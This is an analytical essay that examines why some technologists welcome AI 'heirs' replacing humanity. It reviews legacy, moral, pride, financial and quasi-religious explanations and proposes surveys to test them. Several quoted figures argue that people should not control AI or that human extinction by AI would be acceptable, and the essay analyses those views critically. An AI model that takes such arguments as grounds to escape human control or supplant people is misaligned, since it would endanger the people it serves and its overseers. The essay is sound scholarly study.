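Such a study would need to include people who build AI as well as the general public. This is feasible, since *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public largely the same questions about AI consciousness, with the main topics in random order. Participants would complete the Loyola scale, and the researchers would score its three factors separately. They would also measure the wish to make a difference, the wish to be remembered, fear of death and belief in an afterlife. To rule out simpler explanations, they would need to ask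 about age, gender, parenthood, religion and interest in science fiction.

A small change to Schubert and colleagues' experiment could provide the outcome measure. One group would compare the original three outcomes. A second would compare the same three, except that an AI would carry on human science and art if everyone died. If fewer people in the second group found extinction uniquely bad, people would be counting the AI as at least a partial survivor. The experiment could also vary whether the AI is conscious, and whether it carries on the participant's own field or one that means nothing to them.

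Each motive should lead to a different attitude to AI heirs. People with a strong wish for a legacy should find extinction less bad if the AI continues their own field, whether or not it is conscious. People who mainly care about the next generation should see little improvement unless the AI can fare well or badly, and many may see none at all. If the appeal comes from fear of death, the people who fear it most should find an AI heir most consoling, particularly if they do not believe in an afterlife. If measures of all these motives predict attitudes much less well than occupation or exposure to science fiction does, the motives probably explain little of the appeal of AI heirs.

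The study would also need a separate question about an AI that carries on human work while people are still alive. Otherwise, a participant who would like an AI to finish her research could be mistaken for a successionist. Half the sample should answer the questions about heirs before those about motives, and the other half after, because thinking about one's legacy can change people's answers, as Zaval and colleagues found with climate change.

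Such a study would need about 194 people to detect a correlation of 0.2 between legacy motivation and approval of an AI heir. Showing that the link is stronger among AI researchers than among other people (for example, 0.3 compared with 0.1) would take about 360 people in each group. Recruiting that many AI researchers would be the hardest part, and those willing to answer questions about human extinction might not be typical.

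## What technologists say when they call AI our descendants

Without a survey of AI builders, the best evidence of their motives is what some of them have said in books, interviews and private conversations. Several call future AIs our children, but this reveals little about their motives because parents want different things from their children. One mother wants her son to be happy, another wants him to keep the farm going, and a third wants people to know that he is her son.

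### What each motive would sound like

We can ask what a speaker praises in the future AI, and what would disappoint them about it.

| Reason for accepting an AI heir | What the speaker would praise | What would disappoint the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Care for the next generation | The AI's own good life | An AI that keeps all our books but is miserable, or has no interests |
| Symbolic immortality | Human thought, culture or values going on in the AI | A brilliant AI that keeps nothing of ours |
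| Wish for a legacy | The speaker's part in making it | The same AI, built by someone else |
| Value of intelligence or consciousness in itself | What the AI can do or experience, whatever its origin | A dull AI, even a loyal one |
| Inevitability | Nothing in particular | Nothing, since no choice would have changed the result |

The three motives all depend on some connection between the AI and us, while the last two reasons do not. If superior machines that no human had helped make arrived from another star, someone who values intelligence for its own sake should be almost as willing to leave the Earth to them as to AI that humans built. Someone who wanted a child, a continuation of human culture or credit for a great invention would see them only as invaders.

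### Something of us that lasts

Hans Moravec comes closest to stating a wish for symbolic immortality. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a late-1990s synopsis of his book *Robot*, he predicted that robots could quickly "displace us from existence". He was less alarmed by this than many people because he considered the machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". He thought they would be humanity's best hope of a long-term future, as children had always been, so people ought to give them every advantage and then bow out. Almost everything he praises in the machines is a link to us, so visitors from another star could not take their place in his argument.

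In an earlier passage, from *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec writes that our genes usually survive in our children and relatives, but "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". He seems to have wanted to save those aspects, and he expected culture to pass eventually from one generation of machines to the next without needing human bodies. On this view, a machine can carry on what a person has gained from education and experience better than a child can.

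But Moravec also hoped for a more literal survival than living on through his heirs. In the same book he speculated that a person might survive having every part of their body and brain replaced. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he called robots "a continuation of us" and said they were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, ends *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) by answering the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children". He adds that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that we must make sure their work does not end in "meaningless waste". These lines express a wish for something to last, but Minsky is a weaker example of a legacy motive than he first appears, because he wants the achievement of all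 life to last rather than his own.

Most of the essay, however, is about how people could live longer by replacing worn-out organs and eventually the brain. Minsky tried his ideas on several audiences and was amazed that at least three quarters of each seemed to think human lives were already too long. It worried him that so many people were resigned to dying. But his scientist friends said they could use many centuries to solve the problems that interested them.

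Minsky also considers the objection that the old must die because we need the young to weed out worn-out ideas. He rejects it because humans may be near their intellectual limits, so new generations would still lack the larger ideas. Erikson's generative adult helps the young take over, whereas Minsky would rather go on living and become cleverer. He even says it makes little sense to think of people and machines as "us" and "them", and his robot children are largely ourselves in rebuilt form.

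According to Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, a Silicon Valley host reportedly told dinner guests, all of whom worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their minds instead. This is a guest's paraphrase, so the host may have put it differently. If the paraphrase is fair, he saw children mainly as a way for their parents to continue, which a better technology could replace.

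The clearest statement of symbolic immortality comes from the unnamed researcher who told Vox, after a symposium in New York, that the human spirit would live on in AIs. He did not mention the AIs' happiness or ask for any credit. But he said only that he was "okay with" human extinction on "the cosmic level", which sounds more like consolation than desire. He also seems to have asked very little of the heir. Even if today's models carry something of the human spirit, later ones might learn mostly from other machines, so someone who cared deeply about its survival would presumably want to know whether the AI would keep it.

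### Children, and what is good for them

Richard Sutton compares AI to children to question whether people should control it. David A. Price interviewed him for a *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length. Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child that did the wrong thing, and complained that people simply assume they should control AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying that we guide and teach children but that they "grow into their own beings". This view resembles the communal kind of parenthood in Kotre's table.

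Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct. He thought humanity's end would be OK if people were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, though he did not say that they are. His answer appeals to the good of the universe, while a parent defending a child would more naturally appeal to the good of the child.

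In the interview with Patel, Sutton was also reluctant to do much to guide these offspring. Patel suggested that we should give AIs good values, as parents do, without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop people from educating their children. Sutton then accepted that we might teach general principles. He added that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, which is hard to reconcile with calm about extermination. Sutton is mostly enthusiastic about the establishing part of Erikson's "establishing and guiding".

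Sutton's view of humanity may matter more than his view of children. He told Patel that people who think the present situation is good will be suspicious of change, but that he thinks it is "pretty bad" and is open to change. He seems to have little of what McAdams and de St. Aubin call belief in the species, though he allowed that humanity may be the best thing there has been so far. This fits the speculation that people who lose faith in human recipients look for another kind of heir. But Sutton never says that disappointment with people led him to see AIs as offspring, and the two opinions may be unrelated.

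Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, expresses concern for the heir's own good more clearly. On his blog The Technium, he takes up Moravec's idea that robots are our children and says we should train them for "the inevitable letting go". He argues that if our children never left our control, we would be disappointed and cruel. But Kelly thinks machines are unlikely to replace humanity, and expects people to redefine themselves instead. He is not a successionist, so it is possible to care about robots as a parent might without accepting human extinction.

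Moravec told people to give their progeny every advantage, but he sometimes wrote about these progeny in a way no good parent would. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he expects robot industries to support a retired human race, and says that people should have "few qualms" about keeping even vastly superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage". He reasons that people resist slavery because of needs they inherited, but that an engineer can build a robot to enjoy it. Humans would keep the vote and tax the robots. The synopsis of *Robot* describes a similar arrangement, in which "tame" superintelligences look after us for a while and "wild" ones inherit the future.

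Anyone concerned mainly with the robots' own flourishing would worry about designing them to like captivity, though some philosophers might accept a contented servant, and Moravec could point out that many parents hope for support in old age. His talk of progeny is better evidence of a wish for continuation than of care for the robots.

An account from the musician and computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of these ideas, counts more directly against generativity. He had heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes people too committed to the human species, and he told Price that some researchers think a "mind virus" causes people to favour humans over AI. If Lanier is right, these researchers see ordinary care for the next generation as an obstacle to accepting AI heirs. His account is one critic's memory of conversations, and some of the speakers may have been joking,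 but it fits the objection that people who care most about the young should dislike successionism most.

### Who gets the credit

Technologists seldom say that they want credit for humanity's successor. Moravec looked forward in 1987 to machines in whom "we" could take pride, and Sutton told Patel that we should be proud of giving rise to a great transition in the universe. Sutton also said that finding out how intelligence works was a success for science and the humanities. In both cases the pride is collective, like a patriot's pride in a country. It may also be ordinary professional satisfaction, which people can take in work that won't be remembered.

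Critics attribute a more personal wish to the people who build AI. In Sam Harris's podcast episode *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026; transcript in The Singju Post, 2026), Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, contrasts the race to build AI with nuclear war. He says every side regards nuclear war as a disaster, so each can trust the others to want to avoid it. But he thinks a developer who believes that somebody will build a deadly AI anyway can reason that humanity will be gone whatever he does, and that the machine left behind might as well be his, so that "the end of the world has your logo on it".

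If a developer thinks his own choice cannot change whether humanity dies, the deaths are the same whatever he chooses, so even a slight wish for credit could decide the matter. That wish would count for almost nothing with a developer who thought his work made extinction a little more likely, and who cared about that. Harris therefore needs to show only that builders believe in inevitability, which several of them say openly, and that they would take at least some satisfaction in their machine being the one that remained, not that they have a strong desire for a legacy.

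He has little evidence for that satisfaction. He says the people at the top have accepted the end of the world "subconsciously", a claim they could not easily refute. He also admits he doesn't know who would be left to read the history book they appear in.

Harris's most concrete evidence comes from a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed in The Singju Post (2025). Harris read out a report from a friend who had interviewed people at the very top of the AI companies. When pressed for their reasons, they fell back on determinism, the inevitable replacement of biological life by digital life, and the belief that this would be good anyway. The friend thought their underlying motive was an emotional desire to meet an entity more intelligent than any they had met, along with an "ego religious intuition" that they would somehow be part of it.

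We do not know whom the friend interviewed, and the summary combines many people's views. Even taken at face value, it only partly supports Harris's theory. Feeling part of something greater is close to symbolic immortality, but wanting to meet a superior mind is closer to curiosity, and the friend does not mention credit. Harris adds that some of these people hope AI will cure ageing so that they can live forever, which is a wish for literal immortality. He also told Sam Harris that the arms race between companies and countries is the only story about AI that matters, so by his own account a wish for legacy mainly removes a reason to stop.

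### Intelligence for its own sake

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium that Vox attended at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its subject was the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that we would want it to replace us. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and said that if AI could carry it further and experience bliss we cannot imagine, perhaps we should let it. He asked why anyone would tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".

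In Faggella's picture, the flame we pass to the machine is not particularly ours. It would be just as precious if it had started on another planet, and we, as the torch, need not be mourned once the next one is alight. His successor takes over our role without inheriting anything of our character or work. Faggella also has little affection for humans. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a post in which he calls it a "dumbass ending for earth life" if "dumb apes" go on forever.

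Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, seems to have reasoned in a similar way. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party, which Landymore dates to 2015 in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. According to Tegmark, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution" and thought it would be wrong to restrain it. Vox reports that he accused Musk of "speciesism". These are another guest's recollections, published two years later. If they are accurate, Page objected to unfairness to digital minds and did not argue that they would be our children or carry on our work.

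Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. In notes published under his pseudonym, Beff Jezos, he claims that physics favours futures in which matter captures more energy from its surroundings, and that people should help this process. By this standard it makes no difference whether anything human survives, and he has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

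Verdon calls his movement a "meta-religion" and speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence. Becker would have seen this as a way to be a hero, and he may have been right. But he would have said the same of nationalism, science and raising decent children, so his theory would not explain why some people choose a future of machines and others choose their country.

Some AI researchers express the same concern with intelligence in private. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews them off the record, described some of their views to Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. One man at a workshop said that while everyone else feared for humans, he worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be running things. According to Sun, he thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving. Another said he was far more interested in what AIs would be doing with one another in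 a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun thinks that some people reach this indifference by argument and others because they find the AI future more interesting. Neither explanation involves a wish to outlast death.

Inevitability is the other common theme. Moravec called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", and the AI entrepreneurs Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil have written that our only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Inevitability may lead people to look for something attractive in an AI heir, though it can't make one attractive. Sutton first argued to Patel that succession will happen, then asked how we should feel about it. Moravec predicted our displacement before explaining why it did not alarm him so much. At least in the order of presentation, both men treat kinship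 with the machines as a way to feel about a conclusion they had already reached on other grounds.

### How many people hold the view

People who discuss successionism sometimes say that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers accept it. In a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader took this number as given and asked another whether they felt no anger at the 5 to 10 per cent of people in AI development who would find it acceptable for AI to supplant us. Such repetition shows that people find the figure believable, but not whether it is right.

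Informed observers offer only impressions of how common this view is. Price calls it a niche position with influential believers. Lanier says that few people hold it but that they occupy "stations of great influence". Sun does not think it is common in the AI companies. The researchers she talks to give other reasons for building AI, including optimism about what it will do for people, the belief that nobody can stop it, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" once machines do most of the work.

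Vox, however, says this is not a fringe view, and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium. Their attendance is better evidence that the view has influence than that many people hold it, since people can attend a meeting without sharing its views. Faggella himself told Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke in favor of AI as a tool, that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

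Impressions like these cannot show whether the share is 2 per cent or 20. Suppose a journalist talks at length with 20 researchers, and two say that AI should take over. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent. Her contacts are not a random sample, and she will remember the two alarming conversations best.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Some guests at the drinks after the symposium wanted machines to replace us, while others wanted to extend their own lives, enhance their brains and eventually upload their minds. One biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and he expected only some people to make it through. He might well agree with a survey statement that AI could acceptably supplant humanity as it now exists, yet he apparently hoped that some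 humans would be part of the future. Someone who thinks replacement is inevitable and hates it might hesitate over the same statement. A useful survey would therefore have separate questions on whether people expect AI to replace us, whether they would accept it, and whether they would welcome it.

### Reading motives from public words

The technologists quoted in public are not typical even of those who accept an AI heir. Journalists look for striking lines, and a few speakers supply most of them. Faggella appears in Vox, in Price's essay and in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, and Sutton appears in the last two. If these men care mainly about intelligence or the fate of the universe, that may be because people with theories about such things are more willing to give interviews. An engineer who quietly hopes that some of her work will last has no theory to promote, so she may be less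 likely to be quoted.

Speakers also choose words to persuade. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson compares AIs with future space settlers. He describes both as our descendants, with settlers spreading through physical space and AIs through "mind-space", and concludes that evolution gives us no general reason to be more hostile to one kind of descendant than another. His argument against hostility to AI relies on counting AIs as descendants, but he could make it without feeling parental toward them.

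Audiences probably also find caring for one's children more admirable than wanting credit for ending the world, so we should expect speakers to talk more about children, and less about credit, than their real feelings would justify. Their silence about credit is therefore weak evidence that they do not want it. Harris has the opposite incentive, since he wants the public to object to the race and a story about vanity is likely to make people angry.

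Some people who hold this view won't express it publicly because it is taboo. Vox could attend the symposium only by agreeing not to name anyone except the keynote speakers, and Sun's sources spoke off the record. Moderates may be the least likely to speak publicly. A researcher who hopes humanity will survive, but who would find some comfort in AIs that kept our music and mathematics if it did not, would have to explain herself carefully to avoid sounding like Faggella, and has little reason to try. Lavazza and Vilaça, who propose artificial successors as insurance, hold roughly this position, but they are philosophers, whose job includes arguing for their views. If such moderates are common, and are more motivated by the wish to live on than the outspoken successionists are, public statements will make this motive look less important than it is.

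Bravado can distort private remarks as well. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that people now gain status by building something disruptive under a shocking slogan, such as one start-up's "Cheat on everything". People who call humans monkeys in that setting may partly be trying to show that they are not afraid, and they might answer differently when talking to friends or family.

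Follow-up questions help with some of these problems. Sutton's comparison of AI with children sounded parental until Price asked about extermination, and then Sutton talked about the universe. Interviewers could ask the unnamed researcher at the symposium whether he would still be content if later AIs discarded everything they had learned from human text. They could ask Faggella whether he would be as willing to give up the Earth to conscious machines from another star. People who have never thought about such cases have no prepared answer, so they are more likely to reveal what they want from an heir.

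## Other explanations of the idea's appeal to technologists

Some technologists who praise AI as an heir say little about leaving behind anything lasting of their own, so they may not be seeking a legacy. The idea could appeal to them for at least six other reasons: relief from an uncomfortable conflict, moral conviction, pride in making something, self-interest, a need for something like religion, and a taste for science fiction.

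### Relief from a conflict

In October 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit published *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which asks why the idea spreads, whether or not it is true. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people who make AI more capable know the basic argument that it is dangerous. If machines become far more powerful than people, it is hard to see why people would stay in control.
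2. Almost everyone wants to think of themselves as good.
3. These two thoughts clash. Psychologists call the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance.
4. People constantly recombine old ideas, and they remember and repeat the combinations that ease the discomfort.
5. The story that AI is our rightful heir eases it well. It makes the developer a hero, puts him on the right side of history and promises a good future.

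Kulveit lists four other sources of discomfort: sadness that human achievements may become obsolete, dread of a catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and a habit of equating technology with progress. He expects the discomfort to be strongest among people close to AI development and to grow as very powerful AI approaches.

The sadness about obsolescence overlaps with the legacy motive. An engineer may grieve that nobody will need her work, but an AI heir can console her only if she wants her work to continue, so in her case Kulveit's explanation depends on the legacy motive rather than being an alternative to it.

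Kulveit quotes successionists but does not test whether they felt any discomfort before they adopted the idea. There is experimental evidence that discomfort can change opinions. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, describes a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills in which women went through an initiation before they joined a discussion group. The more embarrassing the initiation, the more highly they rated the discussion, although all of them heard the same dull one. But accepting the end of humanity is a much larger change of mind than thinking better of a dull discussion.

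Developers also have easier ways to feel better about their work. Kulveit mentions the beliefs that it is better for good people to build powerful AI first, that one has to be close to the work to make it safe, and that the risk is not so high. His theory explains why developers want some justification, but not which developers will choose one that accepts human extinction.

The idea's history is a further difficulty for Kulveit's explanation, because Moravec called future machines our descendants in 1987, when no laboratory was close to building them. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining why the idea spreads, not who thought of it first, since he treats Moravec's phrase as old material that people now reuse.

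Several readers disagreed with him in the comments. One thought that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness he describes, because they assume from the start that technological progress is good. Another, who sympathised with successionism, did not work in AI and so felt no guilt about building it. That reader argued that if humanity is likely to destroy itself with some other technology, powerful AI at least gives some form of intelligence a chance to survive.

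A third reader doubted that relief from discomfort is the main reason for the idea's appeal, and thought most people reach their views by reasoning about value, consciousness and the long-term future. Kulveit answered that such reasoning plays a part, but probably not a large one. He said ethics is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so those without much philosophical skill tend to adopt theories that fit what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he has in mind, and that those who examine the arguments find clear mistakes.

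This reply assumes that the arguments are bad. If some are good, they may have persuaded developers, and discomfort explains less of the idea's appeal. Philosophers have also defended positions close to successionism.

### Moral conviction

Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel. On this view, what matters morally is that conscious lives go well, so it should not matter who lives them. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers by critics of this view, argues that it is common among people who develop AI.

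A total utilitarian can prefer AIs to people while thinking the AIs are probably unconscious. Suppose the choice is between 10 billion people and a trillion AIs, and each individual that can feel anything would have one unit of wellbeing. The people's total is 10 billion units. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that the AIs feel anything, their expected total is 5 per cent of a trillion, or 50 billion units, five times the human total.

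In most cases, however, the theory gives little reason to eliminate people. The essayists criticise a proposal by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which AIs with an enormous capacity for wellbeing would receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans would keep the rest. If AIs turned resources into wellbeing a thousand times as efficiently as people do, sparing humanity would reduce total wellbeing by only about 0.01 per cent. The essayists worry that nobody can control the future so precisely. Someone who cares mainly about the total might oppose safeguards that protect people but limit AIs, and so accept a greater risk of extinction.

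The evidence that AI developers hold such views is thin. The essayists cite Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and that another 5 per cent accept it because AI would be fitter to survive. Both figures are one person's impressions. The essayists also point to friendships and marriages between AI company leaders and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These ties don't show whether any of them would accept extinction.

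Matthew Barnett, one of the entrepreneurs who see the AI revolution as inevitable, gives his own moral reasons. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argues that advanced AIs would be complex beings with minds that rival ours. He finds it hard to see how anyone who accepts functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, could be confident that such AIs lack a rich inner life. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he objects to effective altruists' utilitarian arguments for slowing AI down, which he thinks rest on further assumptions, such as that AIs won't have morally valuable consciousness or that misaligned AI will cause immense suffering.

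Barnett's dispute with effective altruists is the best reason to doubt that utilitarianism alone explains successionism, since people with similar moral theories reach opposite conclusions. To accept successionism, a utilitarian also has to believe that AIs will probably be conscious and live well. Barnett is also an entrepreneur whose moral conclusions suit his business, so even if he is sincere, it is unclear why he found the argument convincing.

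#### When does humanity need an heir?

Moral views differ on whether an heir would make extinction any better. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts views into three groups by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct.

On *equivalence views*, only the process of going extinct can be bad. A massacre would be terrible, but if everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. An heir makes no difference on these views, because it can't undo a massacre, and a voluntary ending involves no loss to make up for. On *further-loss views*, extinction is also bad because we lose everything that would have followed, such as happy lives, art and a finished science. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, usually because of human suffering or the harm people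 do to other species, and they have no particular need for a successor.

An AI heir matters mainly on further-loss views, because it might make up some of the loss. Conscious AIs could live happy lives, and perhaps even unconscious ones could finish humanity's scientific work. Torres's list of possible losses includes the "vicarious immortality" of people who hoped that later generations would remember them. The philosopher Günther Anders thought that human extinction would be a second death for everyone who had ever lived. A moral argument can therefore be partly about the wish to live on, and that wish can also be a hidden motive for accepting the argument.

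Some philosophers define humanity so broadly that it could survive the death of every human being. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they are not biological. Torres warns that people who agree that we should avoid human extinction may therefore want very different futures.

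### Pride in what one has made

People tend to overvalue things they have made. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely had participants assemble storage boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets. The participants thought their amateur work was about as valuable as an expert's, and expected others to agree.

Pelled reviews three explanations. People may justify their effort by valuing what it produced, completing a task may make them feel capable, or working on something may make it feel like theirs. Effort alone does not seem enough, because the effect fades when people fail to finish or someone destroys the result. An engineer might therefore be proud of a model that works but much less attached to one the company abandons.

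This kind of attachment can extend to machines. Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, had pairs of people build either one Lego robot together or one each. In both cases, building a robot promoted empathy towards it. This is relevant to AI because large teams build it, although sharing a Lego robot with one other person is quite unlike working in a company of thousands. Tsumura and Yamada also cite an experiment by Sun and Sundar in which people who set up a robot themselves tended to rate it more favourably, partly because they felt a sense of ownership and accomplishment.

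Pride could easily lead a developer to think her AI wiser or kinder than it is, but it is a weaker explanation for wanting that AI to replace humanity. The people who folded origami did not have to give up anything for it, and few parents would let even a beloved child replace everyone else. Pride also can't explain Faggella's view, since he wants a successor that he is not building.

This pride may also weaken as AI does more of the building. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites research in which people who wrote with AI assistance felt less ownership of the text than people who wrote alone. Some people claim to be the author of AI-generated text without feeling that it is theirs. If engineers come to feel this way about models written largely by other models, their pride will fade while the danger grows. Kulveit's explanation would then predict more successionism, while the pride explanation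 would predict less.

### Money, jobs and status

Self-interest gives people a reason to build AI and to think that building it is right. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that when she asked AI researchers in interviews what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea and expected few jobs to be left. Some keep building AI partly to avoid being left behind themselves.

A researcher can earn the same salary without wanting AI to replace humanity, and may lose his job if he says publicly that he does want this. According to AI Frontiers, Michael Druggan, then an employee of the AI company xAI, expressed such views on X. Shortly afterwards, he announced that he no longer worked there because of things he had posted about his "stance on AI philosophy". Financial self-interest should therefore lead people to offer milder justifications or say nothing.

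Status may instead encourage researchers to endorse the idea, since bravado about extinction can impress their friends even if it would appal their employers. Self-interest could then make the view more common in private than in public, but we would expect the same pattern if many people sincerely held an unpopular opinion. It would help to know whether people change their minds after they leave the industry and sell their shares.

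### Cosmic purpose and science fiction

Someone who doesn't believe in God may still want history to have a direction and want to play a part in it. The belief that the universe evolves towards ever greater intelligence offers both. Verdon's "meta-religion" is one example, and an episode of the Vox podcast The Gray Area discusses how successionism borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

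The main evidence for this explanation is the similarity between the two sets of ideas, but this is weak evidence, since many hopeful pictures of the future include some kind of salvation. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which defends several technological philosophies against critics including Torres, argues that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that this is natural and "not especially sinister". A need for purpose might equally lead someone to medicine or politics, so the explanation also has to cover why some people find purpose in machines. Perhaps people with a talent for mathematics or programming find it easy to think of intelligence as the highest good.

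Science fiction could make an AI heir easier to imagine and give readers machine characters they care about. The best evidence is the link that Laakasuo and colleagues found between interest in the genre and approval of mind uploading, which is different from having an AI heir. The genre also contains many machines that kill their makers, so a lifelong reader could just as well have learned to fear AI. Researchers would have to follow teenagers for years to find out whether reading science fiction changes their attitudes.

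### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about who should accept an AI heir, when the view should spread and what should weaken it.

| Explanation | Who should hold the view | When it should spread | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy or symbolic immortality | People who care a lot about lasting | When they think more about what will outlast them | An AI that discards their work or culture |
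| Relief from conflict | Builders who take the danger seriously | As very powerful AI gets closer | Leaving the field, or another comforting story |
| Moral conviction | People who want the greatest total wellbeing and think AIs can have it | As AI consciousness looks more likely | Good evidence that AIs feel nothing or would suffer |
| Pride | People who did much of the building | After successes | Failures, or AI doing most of the work |
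| Money and status | People with a stake in AI, or with friends who admire boldness | As the rewards grow | Selling up, or a cost to their reputation |
| Cosmic purpose | People without a traditional faith who want one | As other sources of purpose weaken | Finding purpose elsewhere |
| Science fiction | Long-standing readers, inside and outside AI | Before they choose a career | Probably very little |

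Nearly all of these explanations would make successionism more common among AI developers than among the public, so finding it there does little to distinguish them. It would be more useful to know when developers adopted the view. If it appeals to them because it relieves conflict, they should adopt it after they start building AI, whereas moral conviction and science fiction may have drawn them to the field. Kulveit's explanation also implies that the view should be more common among builders who find the arguments about danger convincing than among those who dismiss them. If his critic is right that successionists have never taken the dangers seriously, the reverse should be true.

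Another test is how a person responds to new evidence. Suppose scientists showed convincingly that no existing kind of AI could be conscious. Someone who had accepted an AI heir because it would have a happy life should change his mind, or at least wait for another kind of AI. If he immediately found a different reason for the same conclusion, such as the beauty of intelligence, his original argument was probably not what had persuaded him.

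### An heir from a rival, or from aliens

Suppose a developer has accepted that her company's AI will replace humanity. A rival company then builds an AI that is just as capable, would live just as well and would treat people the same way. Would she be equally content for the rival's AI to take over? What if aliens had built it?

| Why she accepts an heir | The rival's AI | The aliens' AI |
|---|---|---|
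| Personal legacy or pride in her work | No | No |
| Money | No | No |
| Symbolic immortality through human culture | Yes, if it carries on the same culture | No |
| Moral conviction about wellbeing | Yes | Yes |
| Belief in cosmic evolution | Yes | Yes |

Only people who don't care where an heir comes from would be satisfied with machines from another star. The rival's AI also separates people who want the heir to be their own from people who only want it to be humanity's. It is harder to predict the response of people who like the idea because it relieves conflict. A developer feels less guilt about a rival's AI, so she has less need for a story that excuses it, but if she mainly dreads the catastrophe, the story might comfort her whoever built the AI.

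If the idea's appeal comes from science fiction, it is unclear whether technologists would prefer the rival's AI to the aliens', because science fiction readers have met lovable machines from every source. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition of humanity would count the rival's AI as human but not the aliens', although a happy alien machine adds as much to total wellbeing as a happy earthly one. Anyone who would reject the aliens' AI because it isn't human cares about kinship as well as wellbeing.

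The question works only if everything else is equal. A developer with purely moral aims might reject a real rival's AI because she expects it to have worse values. The race between AI companies is also weak evidence for vanity, since their staff may be competing for money or because they trust themselves more than the others.

The developer could also say that she would accept the rival's AI because refusing sounds petty. A question about amounts would be harder to answer insincerely. She could be asked how many units of wellbeing the rival's AI civilisation would need before she preferred it to her own AI's, which would enjoy 100. If wellbeing is all she cares about, the answer is anything above 100. If she says 150, she would sacrifice up to 50 units to have built the heir herself.

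### How the causes combine

One person can have several of these reasons, and they may depend on one another. Someone might read novels about friendly robots as a teenager, later join an AI company for the salary, and become uneasy after learning about the dangers of AI. If they then come across an argument that AIs could be happier than people, they may accept it more readily than if they had become a doctor.

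When causes depend on one another for their effect, it makes little sense to ask what share each one explains. Imagine 100 developers, of whom 30 feel a strong conflict about their work and 20 hold a moral theory on which AIs could rightly replace us. If the two are unrelated, about six people have both. Suppose those six become successionists and nobody else does. Removing either cause would leave no successionists, so each is necessary in all six cases.

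A survey of these 100 people could mislead if its analysis treated the two causes as separate influences. The analysis would attribute about 15 per cent of the variation in successionism to the conflict and about 26 per cent to the theory, leaving some 60 per cent apparently unexplained, although the two causes together fully determine the outcome. A weak correlation between legacy motives and successionism would therefore not show that these motives are unimportant. They could matter a great deal, but only among people who already think that an AI can carry something on.

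### Motives and truth

A chemist who longs for a prize may have a strong motive to believe that her new drug works. That motive doesn't show that the drug fails, and other people can test it in a trial. Likewise, a developer may believe in an AI heir because the belief comforts him, but AIs could still have better lives than ours. To assess his belief, we would have to examine whether AIs can be conscious, whether wellbeing is all that matters, and whether anyone has the right to choose AI heirs for everyone else.

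Motives affect how much we should rely on someone's word. If developers would believe in AI heirs whether or not the arguments were good, the fact that many clever developers believe in them is hardly evidence for the idea. If Kulveit's explanation is right, it removes this kind of support but does not affect the arguments themselves.

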